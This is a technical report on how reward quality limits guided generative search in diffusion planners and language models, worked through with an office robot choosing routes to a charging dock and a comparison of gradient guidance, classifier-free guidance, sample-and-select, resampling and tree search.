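# Reward quality as the limit on guided generative search: diagnosing weak rewards and building ones that work across environments

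## What guided generative search is

Guided generative search produces a plan, an answer or an image by using a generative model to propose candidates and a score to steer the proposals or select among them. It leaves the pretrained model unchanged and does the extra computation at the time of use. Researchers use it to plan robot motion, improve language models' answers, make images match their prompts and design proteins. It is also called test-time search, inference-time alignment or guided planning.

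The running example is a robot that has to reach a charging dock on an office floor. It generates whole routes, scores them and drives along one, rather than deciding one step at a time. The *generator* is the pretrained model that proposes routes before any guidance is applied. The *reward* is a numerical score of how good a route is. The *sampler* is the procedure that combines the two to produce the final route. The simplest sampler, best-of-N, draws N routes from the generator and returns the one with the highest score. Other samplers use the score to adjust a route while it is still being generated.

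In *NavDP*, Cai, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a robot much like this one and trained it entirely in simulation, on about 56,000 routes through more than 1,200 indoor scenes. Their generator proposes a batch of routes with 24 waypoints each, and a second network, the critic, scores every route for safety. The critic's training target subtracts a point for each waypoint within half a metre of an obstacle and adds a small bonus where the route moves away from obstacles. The critic receives no information about the goal, so a route that keeps well clear of the furniture can score well even if it heads away from the dock. The generator does receive the goal, and it has to propose routes that go the right way.

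When the robot drives badly, the fault may lie in any of the parts. The generator may never have proposed a good route, or the score may have ranked a worse route above a good one. Or the score may have been fine, but the sampler drew too few routes to find a high-scoring one. These faults are hard to tell apart by watching the robot drive, and each needs a different fix.

### How a route or an answer takes shape

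Many route generators are diffusion models, which represent a route as a list of numbers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, uses a list of waypoints, each a pair of coordinates measured from the robot. To train the model, designers add increasing amounts of random noise to recorded routes until they are unrecognisable, and train a network to predict the noise in a corrupted route.

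Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, a scatter of points with no order to it, and repeats one small update:

$$\tau^{k-1} = \mu(\tau^k, o, k) + \sigma_k z$$

Here $\tau^k$ is the route with $k$ denoising steps left, $o$ is the robot's sensor readings, $\mu$ is the network's slightly cleaner version of the route, and $\sigma_k z$ is fresh noise that shrinks as the process goes on. After enough steps, the starting scatter becomes a drivable path. Candidates differ because each starts from a different scatter.

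The denoising steps that produce a plan are different from the time steps along the route. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that revises all moments of the plan together at every denoising step, so the position of the dock can influence the first metre of the route. Once denoising is finished, the robot carries out only the first action and plans again from wherever it has ended up.

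A language model produces its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the possible answers as a tree in which the prompt is the root, every partial answer is a branching point, and the complete answers are the leaves.

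Both processes produce unfinished candidates along the way. A half-written answer has its first half in final form and nothing after it, while a half-denoised route already has all its waypoints, but their positions are still imprecise. Any score used to guide generation before the end has to work on one of these two kinds of unfinished candidate.

### The reward-tilted distribution

What should a sampler aim for? Always returning the highest-scoring object imaginable is a poor goal, since that object may be a route no robot could drive. The usual target is a compromise, the *reward-tilted distribution*:

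$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Candidate $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under the generator and reward $r(x)$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to one. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. If two candidates differ in reward by $\beta$, the tilt multiplies the odds of the better one against the worse by $e$, about 2.72. A very large $\beta$ leaves the generator's distribution almost unchanged. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-scoring candidate that the generator can produce.

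The exponential is there for a reason. Suppose a designer wants a high average reward but charges a fee for straying from the generator, and measures the straying by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For any distribution $q$ over candidates, the average reward minus the fee works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

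The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $q = p^*$. The tilted distribution $p^*$ therefore gives the best trade-off between reward and divergence from the base distribution, where $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalized.

The notation varies between papers. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes $\alpha$ for $\beta$ and shows that a wide range of samplers approximate this target. *NoiseTilt* (2026) uses $\beta$ as it is used here. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) multiplies the reward by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it, so its warning that a large $\beta$ risks "mode collapse or reward hacking" (outputs that lose their variety, or that exploit flaws in the score) applies to a small $\beta$ in the notation used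 here.

Now suppose the robot has three routes to the dock. Route A heads straight for it but ends at a glass partition. Route B goes the long way round and arrives late. Route C takes a side corridor and arrives promptly. Most of the recorded routes went straight, so the generator is much more likely to produce A than B or C. Let $\beta = 1$.

| Route | Generator probability | True reward | Probability after tilting by true reward | Flawed learned reward | Probability after tilting by flawed reward |
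|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (glass partition) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 3 | 0.89 |
| B (long way round) | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.06 |
| C (side corridor) | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Mean true reward | 0.5 | | 1.06 | | 0.17 |

For the correct reward, we multiply each generator probability by $e$ raised to the reward: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 for B, and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739 for C. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.154, gives the fourth column. Mean true reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.06. A stronger tilt, with $\beta = 0.5$, raises it to 1.59.

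Now suppose the score comes from a critic whose training scenes contained no glass. The critic treats the partition as open floor and gives route A a 3. The sampler is still exact and $\beta$ is still 1, but the robot now picks A about 89% of the time. Its mean true reward falls to 0.17, well below the 0.5 it would get without guidance.

*Regret* measures such losses as the true reward lost compared with a stated better way of choosing. Compared with a planner that always takes C, the exact sampler has a regret of 0.94 with the correct reward and 1.83 with the flawed one. The comparison has to be stated because the regret depends on it. Compared with exact sampling using the correct reward, sampling with the flawed reward has a regret of only 0.90.

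The tilt itself is limited by *coverage*, the probability the generator gives to good candidates, because it can only reweight what the generator already proposes. If route C's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, with the difference going to A and the reward still perfect, C comes up about 0.5% of the time after tilting, and best-of-N needs a thousand draws on average to produce one C. Lu describes the same problem in a sampler that draws many candidates, weights each by its reward and resamples. When good outputs are rare, almost all the weight lands on a handful of draws.

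### Several things called "reward"

The literature uses the word "reward" for more than the two rewards in the example. The *true reward* is the quality that the designer wants, which for the robot is arriving promptly without hitting anything. Usually nobody can compute it during the search, because it depends on what happens when the robot drives. The *learned reward* is the imperfect score that the search uses instead. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the learned reward, and much of the theory concerns the distance between them.

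That distance can be harmless random error, with the critic scoring one route too high and the next too low. *Misspecification* is a systematic difference, and the glass partition is an example. The critic will overrate every route that runs into glass, and drawing more candidates will not average the error away.

A *final score* is the learned reward's score of a finished plan or answer. A *step value* is an estimate, made on an unfinished or still noisy candidate, of how good its completion will be. Uehara and colleagues call it a look-ahead function, and for tilted sampling they give it an exact form:

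$$v(x_k) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}\right) \,\middle|\, x_k\right]$$

The average is over all the ways the unguided generator might finish the candidate $x_k$, and $x_0$ is the finished result. For example, a half-denoised route that is equally likely to end up as A or as C has a plain expected reward of 1, but its step value at $\beta = 1$ is 1.43. The step value is higher because later guided steps can still favour C, the better outcome. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a language model with exact step values can sample from the tilted distribution exactly, one token at a time. Computing exact values is usually infeasible, so practical systems train an approximation or apply a final score to a rough preview.

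A *return predictor* instead predicts the total reward of a trajectory. Janner and colleagues steer Diffuser with one, a separate network trained to predict the total reward of recorded trajectories from noisy copies of them. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) restates their target as $p(x)\exp(J(x))$, which is the tilted distribution with the return predictor $J$ in place of the reward and $\beta = 1$. The drawback is that a return predictor learns facts about its training setting along with the reward, because total reward depends on which floors are slippery and how quickly the robot turns as well as on what the designer values.

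An *environment* here is a setting with its own states, appearance and dynamics, the rules by which actions change states. For example, a new carpet changes the appearance, while swapping a robot's wheels for legs changes the dynamics. Cai and colleagues varied both, testing three robot bodies in a simulated hospital, office and warehouse. *SanD-Planner* (2026) states that learned ranking of trajectories "often fails under distribution shifts", so it selects routes with an explicit geometric formula instead.

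### The claim, and what would support or undermine it

This report examines the claim that improving the reward often helps more than improving the sampler. In the three-route example, no setting of $\beta$ with the flawed score gets the robot back to the 0.5 of unguided generation. Setting $\beta = 2$ gives 0.30, $\beta = 0.5$ gives 0.05, and best-of-4 gives 0.04. With the correct score, even best-of-2, about the simplest sampler possible, reaches 0.83. In this example, though, the error falls on the route the generator produces most often, and an error in a real reward may fall where it does no harm.

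Testing whether the reward matters more than the sampler requires a way to compare them, since improvements to the two have no common unit. The cleanest evidence comes from two experiments. The first replaces only the score, keeping the generator, sampler and computing budget fixed, and measures the change in true reward. The second keeps the score fixed and replaces the sampler. A larger change from replacing the score supports the claim that the reward matters more, while a smaller one weakens it.

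*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made swaps of this sort in image generation. Its judge scores each image by prompting an off-the-shelf multimodal model with specific questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas, and it works even on the blurry previews that appear early in denoising. Given early previews of two candidates for a counting prompt, one of which would end up correct, the judge ordered the pair correctly 86% of the time. ImageReward, a widely used reward model, did so 52% of the time, barely above chance. Putting the new score into three existing search procedures significantly improved each of them. The paper also cites earlier work in which none of the ImageReward-guided searches tested beat plain best-of-N with the same amount of compute. This is good evidence for the claim, although the new judge's questions closely track what the main benchmark checks.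 The sampler still mattered, since cleverer searches did beat best-of-N once the score was good.

A search that finds good candidates and then discards them also supports the claim. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), an audit of language models that plan workflows, found between 18 and 34 tasks, depending on the model and run, on which a correct plan was among the candidates but the selection step returned a wrong one. More sampling would not have helped on those tasks unless it also changed the selection.

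*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows that if a learned score has correlation $\rho$ with true quality, best-of-N delivers a fraction $\rho$ of the gain that a perfect score would. If quality follows a bell curve, a score with correlation 0.5 needs about 1,000 candidates to match the gain from a perfect score with 12. This formula can understate the harm from a weak score because it assumes errors are well-behaved enough that more search never hurts. The critic that misreads glass breaks that assumption.

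Theoretical work also shows that no sampler can make up for a bad score in general. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection algorithm there are cases where regret is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$. Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the learned reward's mean squared error on the generator's own outputs, and $C$ measures how thinly the generator covers the good answers. For a planner that always takes route C, the coverage number is 10 when the generator gives that route a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 when it gives 0.001. This is a worst-case result, and it does not establish that reward quality is the limit, because the bound depends equally on coverage and reward error.

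There is also evidence that the limit can lie in how a system uses a reward. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) studied systems that learn to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. They found that the method for turning a learned value function into behaviour often mattered more than the method for learning the value function. On one simulated running task, the same value-learning method scored 71 with one common way of using the values and 101 with another. This is only loosely comparable to a difference between samplers, because most of those systems train a new policy instead of searching at the moment of use. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the robot's in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, and they did compare samplers. After training and testing more than 6,000 diffusion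 models, they report that drawing unguided plans and selecting among them can beat guiding the denoising itself.

The balance may depend on how hard the reward is to get right. According to *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025), earlier work on guided planning focused on sampling quality because that was the main bottleneck in the tasks of the time, where the guiding score was smooth and simple or expert demonstrations were available. In *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) writes that at an earlier stage, inaccurate dynamics models were a major obstacle to planning, and that once sequence models had improved on them, the search algorithms around those models became the limit.

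Even when a score is bad, it may not be what limits the search. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that selecting actions with a robot's learned value function gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than selecting at random. But a better score would have had little room to help, because in 82% of the situations they tested, all eight candidate actions led to the same outcome. Even an oracle, a selector given each candidate's outcome in advance, beat random selection by only 1.40 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

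When candidates differ, an oracle that always picks the best one shows the most that selection could gain. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, drew 16 trajectories per scene from a driving planner with one camera and measured how far each strayed from the path the car took. A random pick was off by 3.76 metres on average, the best learned selector by 3.09 and an oracle by 1.67, so the learned selector closed about a third of the gap between random and oracle. Some of the rest may be impossible for any selector to close, because the oracle is given the path the driver chose from several reasonable ones. With four cameras instead of one, a random pick was off by only 1.98 metres, so the extra views reduced the error far more than the best learned selector did with one camera.

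## How a reward steers the sampler

A score can be good enough for one sampler and useless for another, because samplers use different properties of it. Some use only the order in which it ranks finished routes, while others use its slope, which is how fast the score changes as a waypoint moves. Suppose the true reward rises by one point for every metre that a waypoint moves away from a wall. A learned reward matches it except for a ripple, a hundredth of a point high, that repeats every centimetre. The ripple is too small to change the ranking of two noticeably different routes. But its slope reaches 6.3 points per metre, so at many positions the learned reward increases towards the wall, and a sampler that follows the slope would push the waypoint in that direction.

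Adding three points to the reward for every route through one corridor leaves the slopes inside each corridor correct but can make comparisons between corridors wrong.

### Diffuser and gradient guidance

Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues published in 2022, is the starting point for much of the work on guided diffusion planning. It combines its return predictor with a separately trained trajectory model, which stores each plan as a grid with one column of states and actions per time step. The robot acts in a loop:

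1. Observe the current state and start with a plan made of pure noise.
2. Use the trajectory model to compute a slightly cleaner plan, the denoising mean $\mu$.
3. Shift $\mu$ a little in the direction that most increases the predicted return, and add fresh noise.
4. Overwrite the first state of the plan with the robot's real state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plan is clean, carry out its first action, and go back to step 1.

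Step 3 adds one term to the ordinary denoising update:

$$\tau^{k-1} = \mu + \alpha\,\sigma_k^2\,\nabla J(\mu) + \sigma_k z$$

Here $J$ is the return predictor, $\nabla J(\mu)$ is its gradient at the denoising mean, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. The term comes from the reward-tilted distribution, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$. The predictor is roughly linear near $\mu$, so tilting multiplies the Gaussian around $\mu$ by $\exp(\alpha \nabla J(\mu)\cdot(\tau-\mu))$. This shifts the Gaussian's mean by $\alpha\sigma_k^2\nabla J(\mu)$ without changing its variance.

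The factor $\sigma_k^2$ makes the shift largest when the plan is noisiest. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a slope of 2 points per metre, a step with half a metre of noise moves the waypoint by 5 centimetres, while one with 5 centimetres of noise moves it by half a millimetre. The predictor's slopes therefore matter most on plans that barely resemble routes. Training only penalises errors in the predicted return, so it does not check those slopes directly.

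This method is called classifier guidance because image researchers first used it with the gradient of an image classifier. The right guidance strength, $\alpha$, can vary widely. Janner and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ on nearly every task but needed 0.0001 on one dataset of a hopping robot.

Guided Diffuser averaged 77.5 on simulated running tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded-experience tasks on which random behaviour scores 0 and expert behaviour scores 100. Plain imitation of the recordings averaged 51.9, and the best earlier method averaged 78.9. The comparison includes no unguided Diffuser, so it does not show how much the gradient contributed. The planning procedure can also matter a great deal, since Diffuser's trajectory model performed no better than random when used inside a conventional trajectory optimiser.

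### Guiding with a target return

Classifier-free guidance needs no return predictor. The designers train the trajectory model with each trajectory's return as an extra input, and blank out that input at random so that the model also learns to denoise without it. At the time of use, they supply the return they want. If $\epsilon$ is the model's noise prediction, $R$ the target return and $\varnothing$ the blank, the sampler uses

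$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\tau^k, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(\tau^k, R) - \epsilon(\tau^k, \varnothing)]$$

With $w = 1$, this is the model's ordinary prediction for a trajectory with return $R$. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes such trajectories from the rest.

The method doesn't use slopes, but it needs a realistic target return, which changes as the task goes on. Suppose the robot loses a point for every step until it reaches the dock. From 40 steps away the best possible return is −40, and from 10 steps away it is −10. A fixed target of −10 is impossible at the start, so the model has no recorded trajectory that achieves it from that position. Lu and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason why classifier-free guidance did not beat classifier guidance in their planners, although image researchers usually prefer it. They also found that always requesting the highest return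 in the data could produce unrealistic or unstable plans, so they tuned the target separately for each task.

### Selecting among finished plans

Sample-and-select is best-of-N applied to unguided plans, with a critic scoring the finished plans. The critic is easier to train because it scores only clean plans. Lu and colleagues trained clean-plan critics for 200,000 steps and noisy-plan critics for a million. Sample-and-select also has no guidance strength or target return to tune, but it must generate N plans for every decision instead of one.

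Only the order of the scores matters, especially at the top. Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in a large simulated maze. A single draw often missed the good routes. With 500 or 5,000 candidates, the method tended to choose routes that were unlike any in the recordings and that the critic overrated. Drawing more candidates produced more that the critic overrated, an effect that the theory of best-of-N makes precise.

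Ki and colleagues propose learning where denoising should start. A small network shifts the starting noise towards regions that turn into high-value plans, and a penalty keeps the shifted noise close to the standard noise. On four D4RL tasks, this method matched or beat sample-and-select while drawing only one plan per decision.

### Resampling and tree search

Particle resampling denoises a group of unfinished plans, called particles, together. Every few steps, the sampler scores the particles, copies those with high scores and drops those with low scores, keeping the group the same size. To approximate the reward-tilted distribution, it copies each particle in proportion to $\exp((v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})/\beta)$, where $v_{\text{new}}$ is the particle's current step value and $v_{\text{old}}$ is its step value at the previous resampling.

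Suppose 100 half-denoised routes all had the same step value earlier. Fifty are now certain to become route B from the earlier example (reward 1), and the other fifty are equally likely to become A (reward 0) or C (reward 2). At $\beta = 1$, the exact step value is 1 for each route in the first group and, as before, 1.43 for each in the second. Resampling leaves about 39 routes bound for B and 61 undecided, which gives later steps more chances to produce C. A network trained to predict the average reward would score every route at 1, so resampling with its scores would favor neither group.

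Resampling doesn't need gradients, so it works even with a yes-or-no score. But the score has to be useful before the plan is finished. If a promising plan scores too low early on, the sampler may drop every copy of it, and later scores cannot bring it back.

Tree search keeps earlier plans and can branch from them again, and some versions backtrack when scores get worse. It needs scores that show which branches are worth searching further. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* points out that planners that search step by step typically train a value estimator for each task, which makes them hard to use on tasks without training data.

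### Rewards with no usable slope

Gradient guidance cannot use a reward that is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise. A route that stops five centimetres short and one that stops five metres short both score 0, and moving a waypoint slightly changes neither score. In *AdaptDiffuser*, Liang, Mu and colleagues (2023) explain that the gradient of such a reward is a Dirac delta, zero everywhere except for an infinite spike at the goal.

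The simplest fix is to drop the reward gradient. Diffuser could already plan without one by writing the goal into the last position of the plan at every denoising step and letting the model fill in the rest, much as an image model fills in a missing patch. Janner and colleagues reported that this method scored 119.5 on Maze2D, a set of D4RL tasks in which a point has to reach a goal in a maze.

Fixing a position only works if the designer knows when the plan should be there. Liang and colleagues added a gold coin that the planner had to collect on the way to the goal, at no particular time step. They guided the plan with the total distance between its positions and the coin:

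$$J(\tau) = -\sum_t \lVert s_t - s_{\text{coin}} \rVert$$

Unlike the original reward, this one has a useful slope almost everywhere. But it is slightly wrong, because it penalises every position for being far from the coin when passing it once would be enough. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* therefore selects among finished plans by their closest approach to the coin, which is what the designer cares about, but still guides denoising with the sum because its slopes are better.

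Liang and colleagues also retrained the generator on its own best plans. They generated plans with guidance, worked out actions to carry them out, and discarded plans whose predicted states differed too much from the states those actions led to. They then trained on the remaining plans with high rewards. The average Maze2D score rose from 119.5 to 144.3. On a robot-arm task for which the planner had no expert examples, the score rose from 31.7 to 37.5.

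These gains come from a better generator. The gradient in the guidance formula only shifts $\mu$, and Liang and colleagues argue that if $\mu$ is far from any good trajectory, even strong guidance will produce a poor plan. This is a good argument for improving the generator before the reward when tasks are far from the training data.

### Rewards with several peaks

A gradient points toward higher reward from the current plan, so following it may lead to a nearby peak that isn't the highest. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* tests this with a robot arm that must choose where to stack blocks. The guide has a wide peak at a mediocre location and a narrow peak at the best one. Gradient-guided Diffuser scored 31.1 and sample-and-select scored 35.7, and methods of both kinds often stacked the blocks at the mediocre location.

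The proposed planner first generates a varied set of complete plans, using a term that pushes them apart. The paper calls this "particle guidance", but it involves no resampling. The planner then picks a random moment in each plan, keeps everything before that moment, adds some noise to the plan and denoises it again with the reward's gradient. Finally, it selects the plan with the highest guide score.

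This planner scored 66.8 with the same guide. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since sample-and-select scored only 36.2 even with four times its usual computation. The paper credits much of the advantage to the term that pushes plans apart, but its own ablation on the block task does not support this. Removing that term lowered the score only to 66.6, while removing the second stage lowered it to 35.5.

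Here a better sampler almost doubles the score with the same reward, which is direct evidence that the reward is not always the limit. However, the task's two peaks were chosen to trap a local search. On two simpler block tasks, where each block has one known target, the planner averaged 49.1 and sample-and-select averaged 45.6.

### Guidance that pushes plans off the data

Even a perfectly trained return predictor can give the wrong slopes. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average reward of the clean plans a noisy plan might become, but the tilted distribution requires the exact step value, which is the logarithm of the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) uses this difference to explain why guided plans cut through walls.

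Suppose a noisy route will end as C with probability $q$ and otherwise as A, where C has a reward of 2 and A has a reward of 0. The average reward is $2q$, so its slope with respect to $q$ is always 2. At $\beta = 1$, the exact step value is $\log(1 + 6.39q)$, whose slope is 3.9 when $q$ is 0.1 and 0.95 when $q$ is 0.9. The predictor's guidance is therefore about half as strong as it should be in the first case and about twice as strong in the second, so no single guidance strength corrects both errors.

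Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy plans the error in the gradient is at least

$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_k}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the plan, $1-\alpha_k$ is the share of noise in it (this $\alpha_k$ is unrelated to the guidance strength), and $c$ is a constant independent of $d$. Making a plan four times as long doubles this bound. The proof shows that such plans exist, but not how often a sampler encounters them.

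Local manifold projection corrects the plan after every guided step by pulling it back towards the recorded trajectories. The sampler estimates the noise-free plan, finds the recorded trajectories most similar to it and adds the current amount of noise to them. It then finds the directions in which those neighbours vary and removes any part of the plan that lies outside them. The method needs no extra training. Adding it to Diffuser raised the average score on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, from 13.3 to 34.2. Adding it to a planner that first chooses subgoals and then plans the movement between them raised the average from 55.3 to 86.7.

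Some of the errors the projection corrects probably have nothing to do with the reward, since the planner received only a start and a goal in the test that counted plans passing through walls. The projection also cannot detect a bad plan that resembles the recordings. Route A, which ends at the glass partition, is the most common route in the running example's data, so the projection would leave it unchanged no matter how much the critic overrated it.

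### Rewards that stop at the end of the plan

A plan that covers only the next few seconds can collect a small reward now and miss a large one later. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three-step plans. One branch gives more reward within those steps, while the other leads to a reward of 10 just after they end. A guide that adds up the rewards inside the plan steers the sampler toward the first branch.

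Their guides use the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. $Q$ is the expected long-term return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V$ is the expected return from that state under the current policy. Both include rewards beyond the end of the plan. In the example, the first action of the short-sighted branch has an advantage of −7 and every other action has an advantage of 0, so the guide steers the sampler toward the branch that leads to the large reward.

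One guide sums the gradients of the advantages. The other multiplies each gradient by $1/(1+e^{A})$, which is 0.5 when the advantage is 0 and about 0.05 when it is 3. This weakens the push towards actions with high learned advantages, which limits the damage when those advantages are overestimated.

Foffano and colleagues use the guided plans to train a policy that chooses the robot's actions. On a simulated running task, the first guide reached a final return of 4,865, compared with 4,188 for a guide based on the rewards inside the plan. The gains on a walking task and a reaching task were small compared with the variation between runs, and on a hopping task both guides did slightly worse than the reward-based one. Foffano and colleagues think the hopping result is chance, since every method did about equally well on that task. Most of the evidence for the repair therefore comes from the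 running task, one of the four tested.

A critic can also estimate reward beyond the end of the plan without computing advantages. Lu and colleagues train theirs to predict the reward from the current moment to the end of the episode, however short the plan. Both approaches depend on the training environment, as the return predictor does, but they also depend on it to predict what happens after the plan ends.

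### Comparing the methods in one planner

The studies so far used different planners, so their results are hard to compare. Lu and colleagues searched for the best combination of components across more than 6,000 trained models, then changed one component at a time. Their final planner, Diffusion Veteran, selects among 50 unguided plans. The table gives its average scores over 500 episodes per task when only the guidance method changes. In the Kitchen tasks, a robot arm works through several stages in a simulated kitchen.

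| Method | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or selection | 37.2 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Classifier guidance | 107.4 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 93.5 | 50.6 | 83.8 |
| Sample-and-select | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

Sample-and-select did best overall. In Kitchen, it tied with classifier-free guidance when plans contained every fourth time step, but classifier-free guidance did better when they contained every second step, reaching 88.6. In AntMaze, classifier-free guidance did worse than no guidance, even after tuning.

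Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern to data quality. The Maze2D and AntMaze data contain many near-optimal trajectories, so an unguided generator often produces good plans and the critic only has to select one. Most Kitchen trajectories are mediocre. If 5% of the generator's plans are good, 50 draws contain at least one good plan about 92% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time if only 0.1% are good. Guidance that changes the plans themselves is more useful when good plans are that rare.

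They present this as a hypothesis, and their later tests on a simulated robot hand weakly support it. The tests include expert and poorer data for the same four tasks. On the expert data, sample-and-select averages 115.4 and classifier-free guidance averages 111.7. On the poorer data they are almost level, at 23.6 and 23.8. But the lead on expert data comes from a single hammering task, and classifier-free guidance did better at turning a pen.

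The ranking also depends on the rest of the planner. When AntMaze plans contained every time step instead of every 25th, classifier guidance scored 66.6 and sample-and-select 57.8. The two methods also use different amounts of computation, because sample-and-select generates 50 plans for each decision.

Changing the sampler also changes how hard the reward is to learn. A critic for finished plans and a predictor for noisy ones can have the same training target, but the predictor has much less information to work from. Sample-and-select may perform better partly because its scores are more accurate. If so, some of its advantage comes from the reward, even though the experiment appears to change only the sampler.

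Diffusion Veteran scored 83.2 on AntMaze, far above the 13.3 reported for Diffuser. Guidance cannot account for most of that gap, because Diffusion Veteran still scored 68.3 with no guidance or selection. It also uses a different network, spaces its planned states further apart, and generates only states, leaving a second network to work out the actions. When Lu and colleagues made it generate states and actions together and changed nothing else, its score fell from 83.2 to 11.3. The drop was that large partly because the planned states are 25 time steps apart. With a state at every time step, the same change lowered the score only from 57.8 to 44.2.

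### Which reward errors each method tolerates least

A designer who knows how a reward tends to fail can choose a sampler that depends less on the faulty property. For example, sample-and-select suits a reward that ranks plans well but has rough gradients, provided the generator proposes good plans often enough.

| Method | What it needs from the reward | Error it tolerates least | Error that does it little harm |
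|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | Accurate slopes on noisy plans | Flat regions, ripples and false peaks | The same amount added to every score |
| Classifier-free guidance | Accurate returns in the training data and a sensible target | A target that no plan from the current state can reach | All returns rescaled, if the target changes with them |
| Sample-and-select | Correct ranking of finished plans | A very high score for a rare bad plan | Any distortion that keeps the order |
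| Particle resampling | Accurate step values partway through | A low early score for a plan that would end well | The same amount added to every candidate's score |
| Tree search | Scores that show which branches to extend | A high score for a whole family of bad plans | A low early score for one branch, if the search returns to it |

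## Finding out whether the reward or the sampler sets the limit

Suppose the office robot drives up to the glass partition, and its designer knows that the side corridor would have worked. The designer can score both routes with the learned reward. If the side-corridor route scores higher, the sampler missed a plan with a better score. If it doesn't, the reward ranked the routes wrongly, and even a perfect search for high scores would not have favored the side corridor.

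### Testing one failed case

The test needs a failed plan and a second plan that scores higher on the true reward. The second plan could come from a human driver or from a planner too slow for everyday use.

1. Score both plans with the learned reward. If the better plan scores lower, the reward is at fault.
2. If the better plan scores higher, draw many plans from the generator without guidance and count those that are about as good.
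3. If such plans appear, the sampler is at fault, because it failed to find or keep them. If none appear, the generator is the limit.

In the three-route example, the critic that misreads glass gives route A a 3 and route C a 2, so the reward is at fault. Suppose a corrected critic scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, and best-of-4 returns B. C scores higher than B, so the sampler missed it. The generator proposes C only 10% of the time, so four draws contain no C about 66% of the time. With 30 draws, that falls to about 4%.

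If 1,000 draws in step 3 contain no good plan, that doesn't prove the generator can't produce one, but the designer can be 95% confident that the probability of a good plan is below about 0.3% per draw. With a probability that low, a sampler that draws 50 plans would find a good one at most about 14% of the time.

A sampler that aims for the reward-tilted distribution picks its output at random. In the three-route example, it returned B slightly more often than C even with the correct reward, so a single B is not an error. The designer has to repeat the run to see how often each route comes up. A sampler that drops candidates early can lose C because of a bad step value, even though the final score ranks C correctly. The problem is then in the scoring, although it looks like a sampler problem. Logging the scores when routes like C are dropped would reveal it.

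The test also compares only two plans. A third plan that is worse than both may score higher than either, and a stronger sampler would then return it. So when the test suggests that the sampler is the limit, the designer should try a stronger sampler and check that the true reward goes up.

### Crossing two rewards with two samplers

To test a whole system, the designer can combine the score swap with the sampler swap, running the same tasks and generator with all four pairings of reward and sampler. One reward is learned, and the other is the true reward, which is often available during testing. For example, a simulator can drive every candidate route and record which ones reached the dock. The success rates below are invented.

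| | Cheap sampler | Strong sampler | Gain from the strong sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 52% | 54% | 2 points |
| True reward | 81% | 88% | 7 points |
| Gain from the true reward | 29 points | 34 points | |

Here the reward is the main limit. Replacing it adds at least 29 points, while replacing the sampler adds at most 7. The difference between the two sampler gains, 7 − 2 = 5 points, is the *interaction*. It is positive because the strong sampler helps more when the reward is good. A designer who tried the strong sampler only with the learned reward would see a gain of 2 points and might abandon it, although it would add 7 points once the reward was fixed.

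This comparison is biased towards finding that the reward sets the limit, because it tests the best possible reward against a sampler that is only better than the current one. The designer can reduce the bias by making the strong sampler as strong as the test budget allows, even if it would be too slow for real use. Any real replacement for the learned reward will also be imperfect, so 29 points is the most it could gain. But it would need only about 7% of that gain to match the 2 points from the strong sampler. The 12% of tasks that fail even with the true reward and the strong sampler probably need a better generator.

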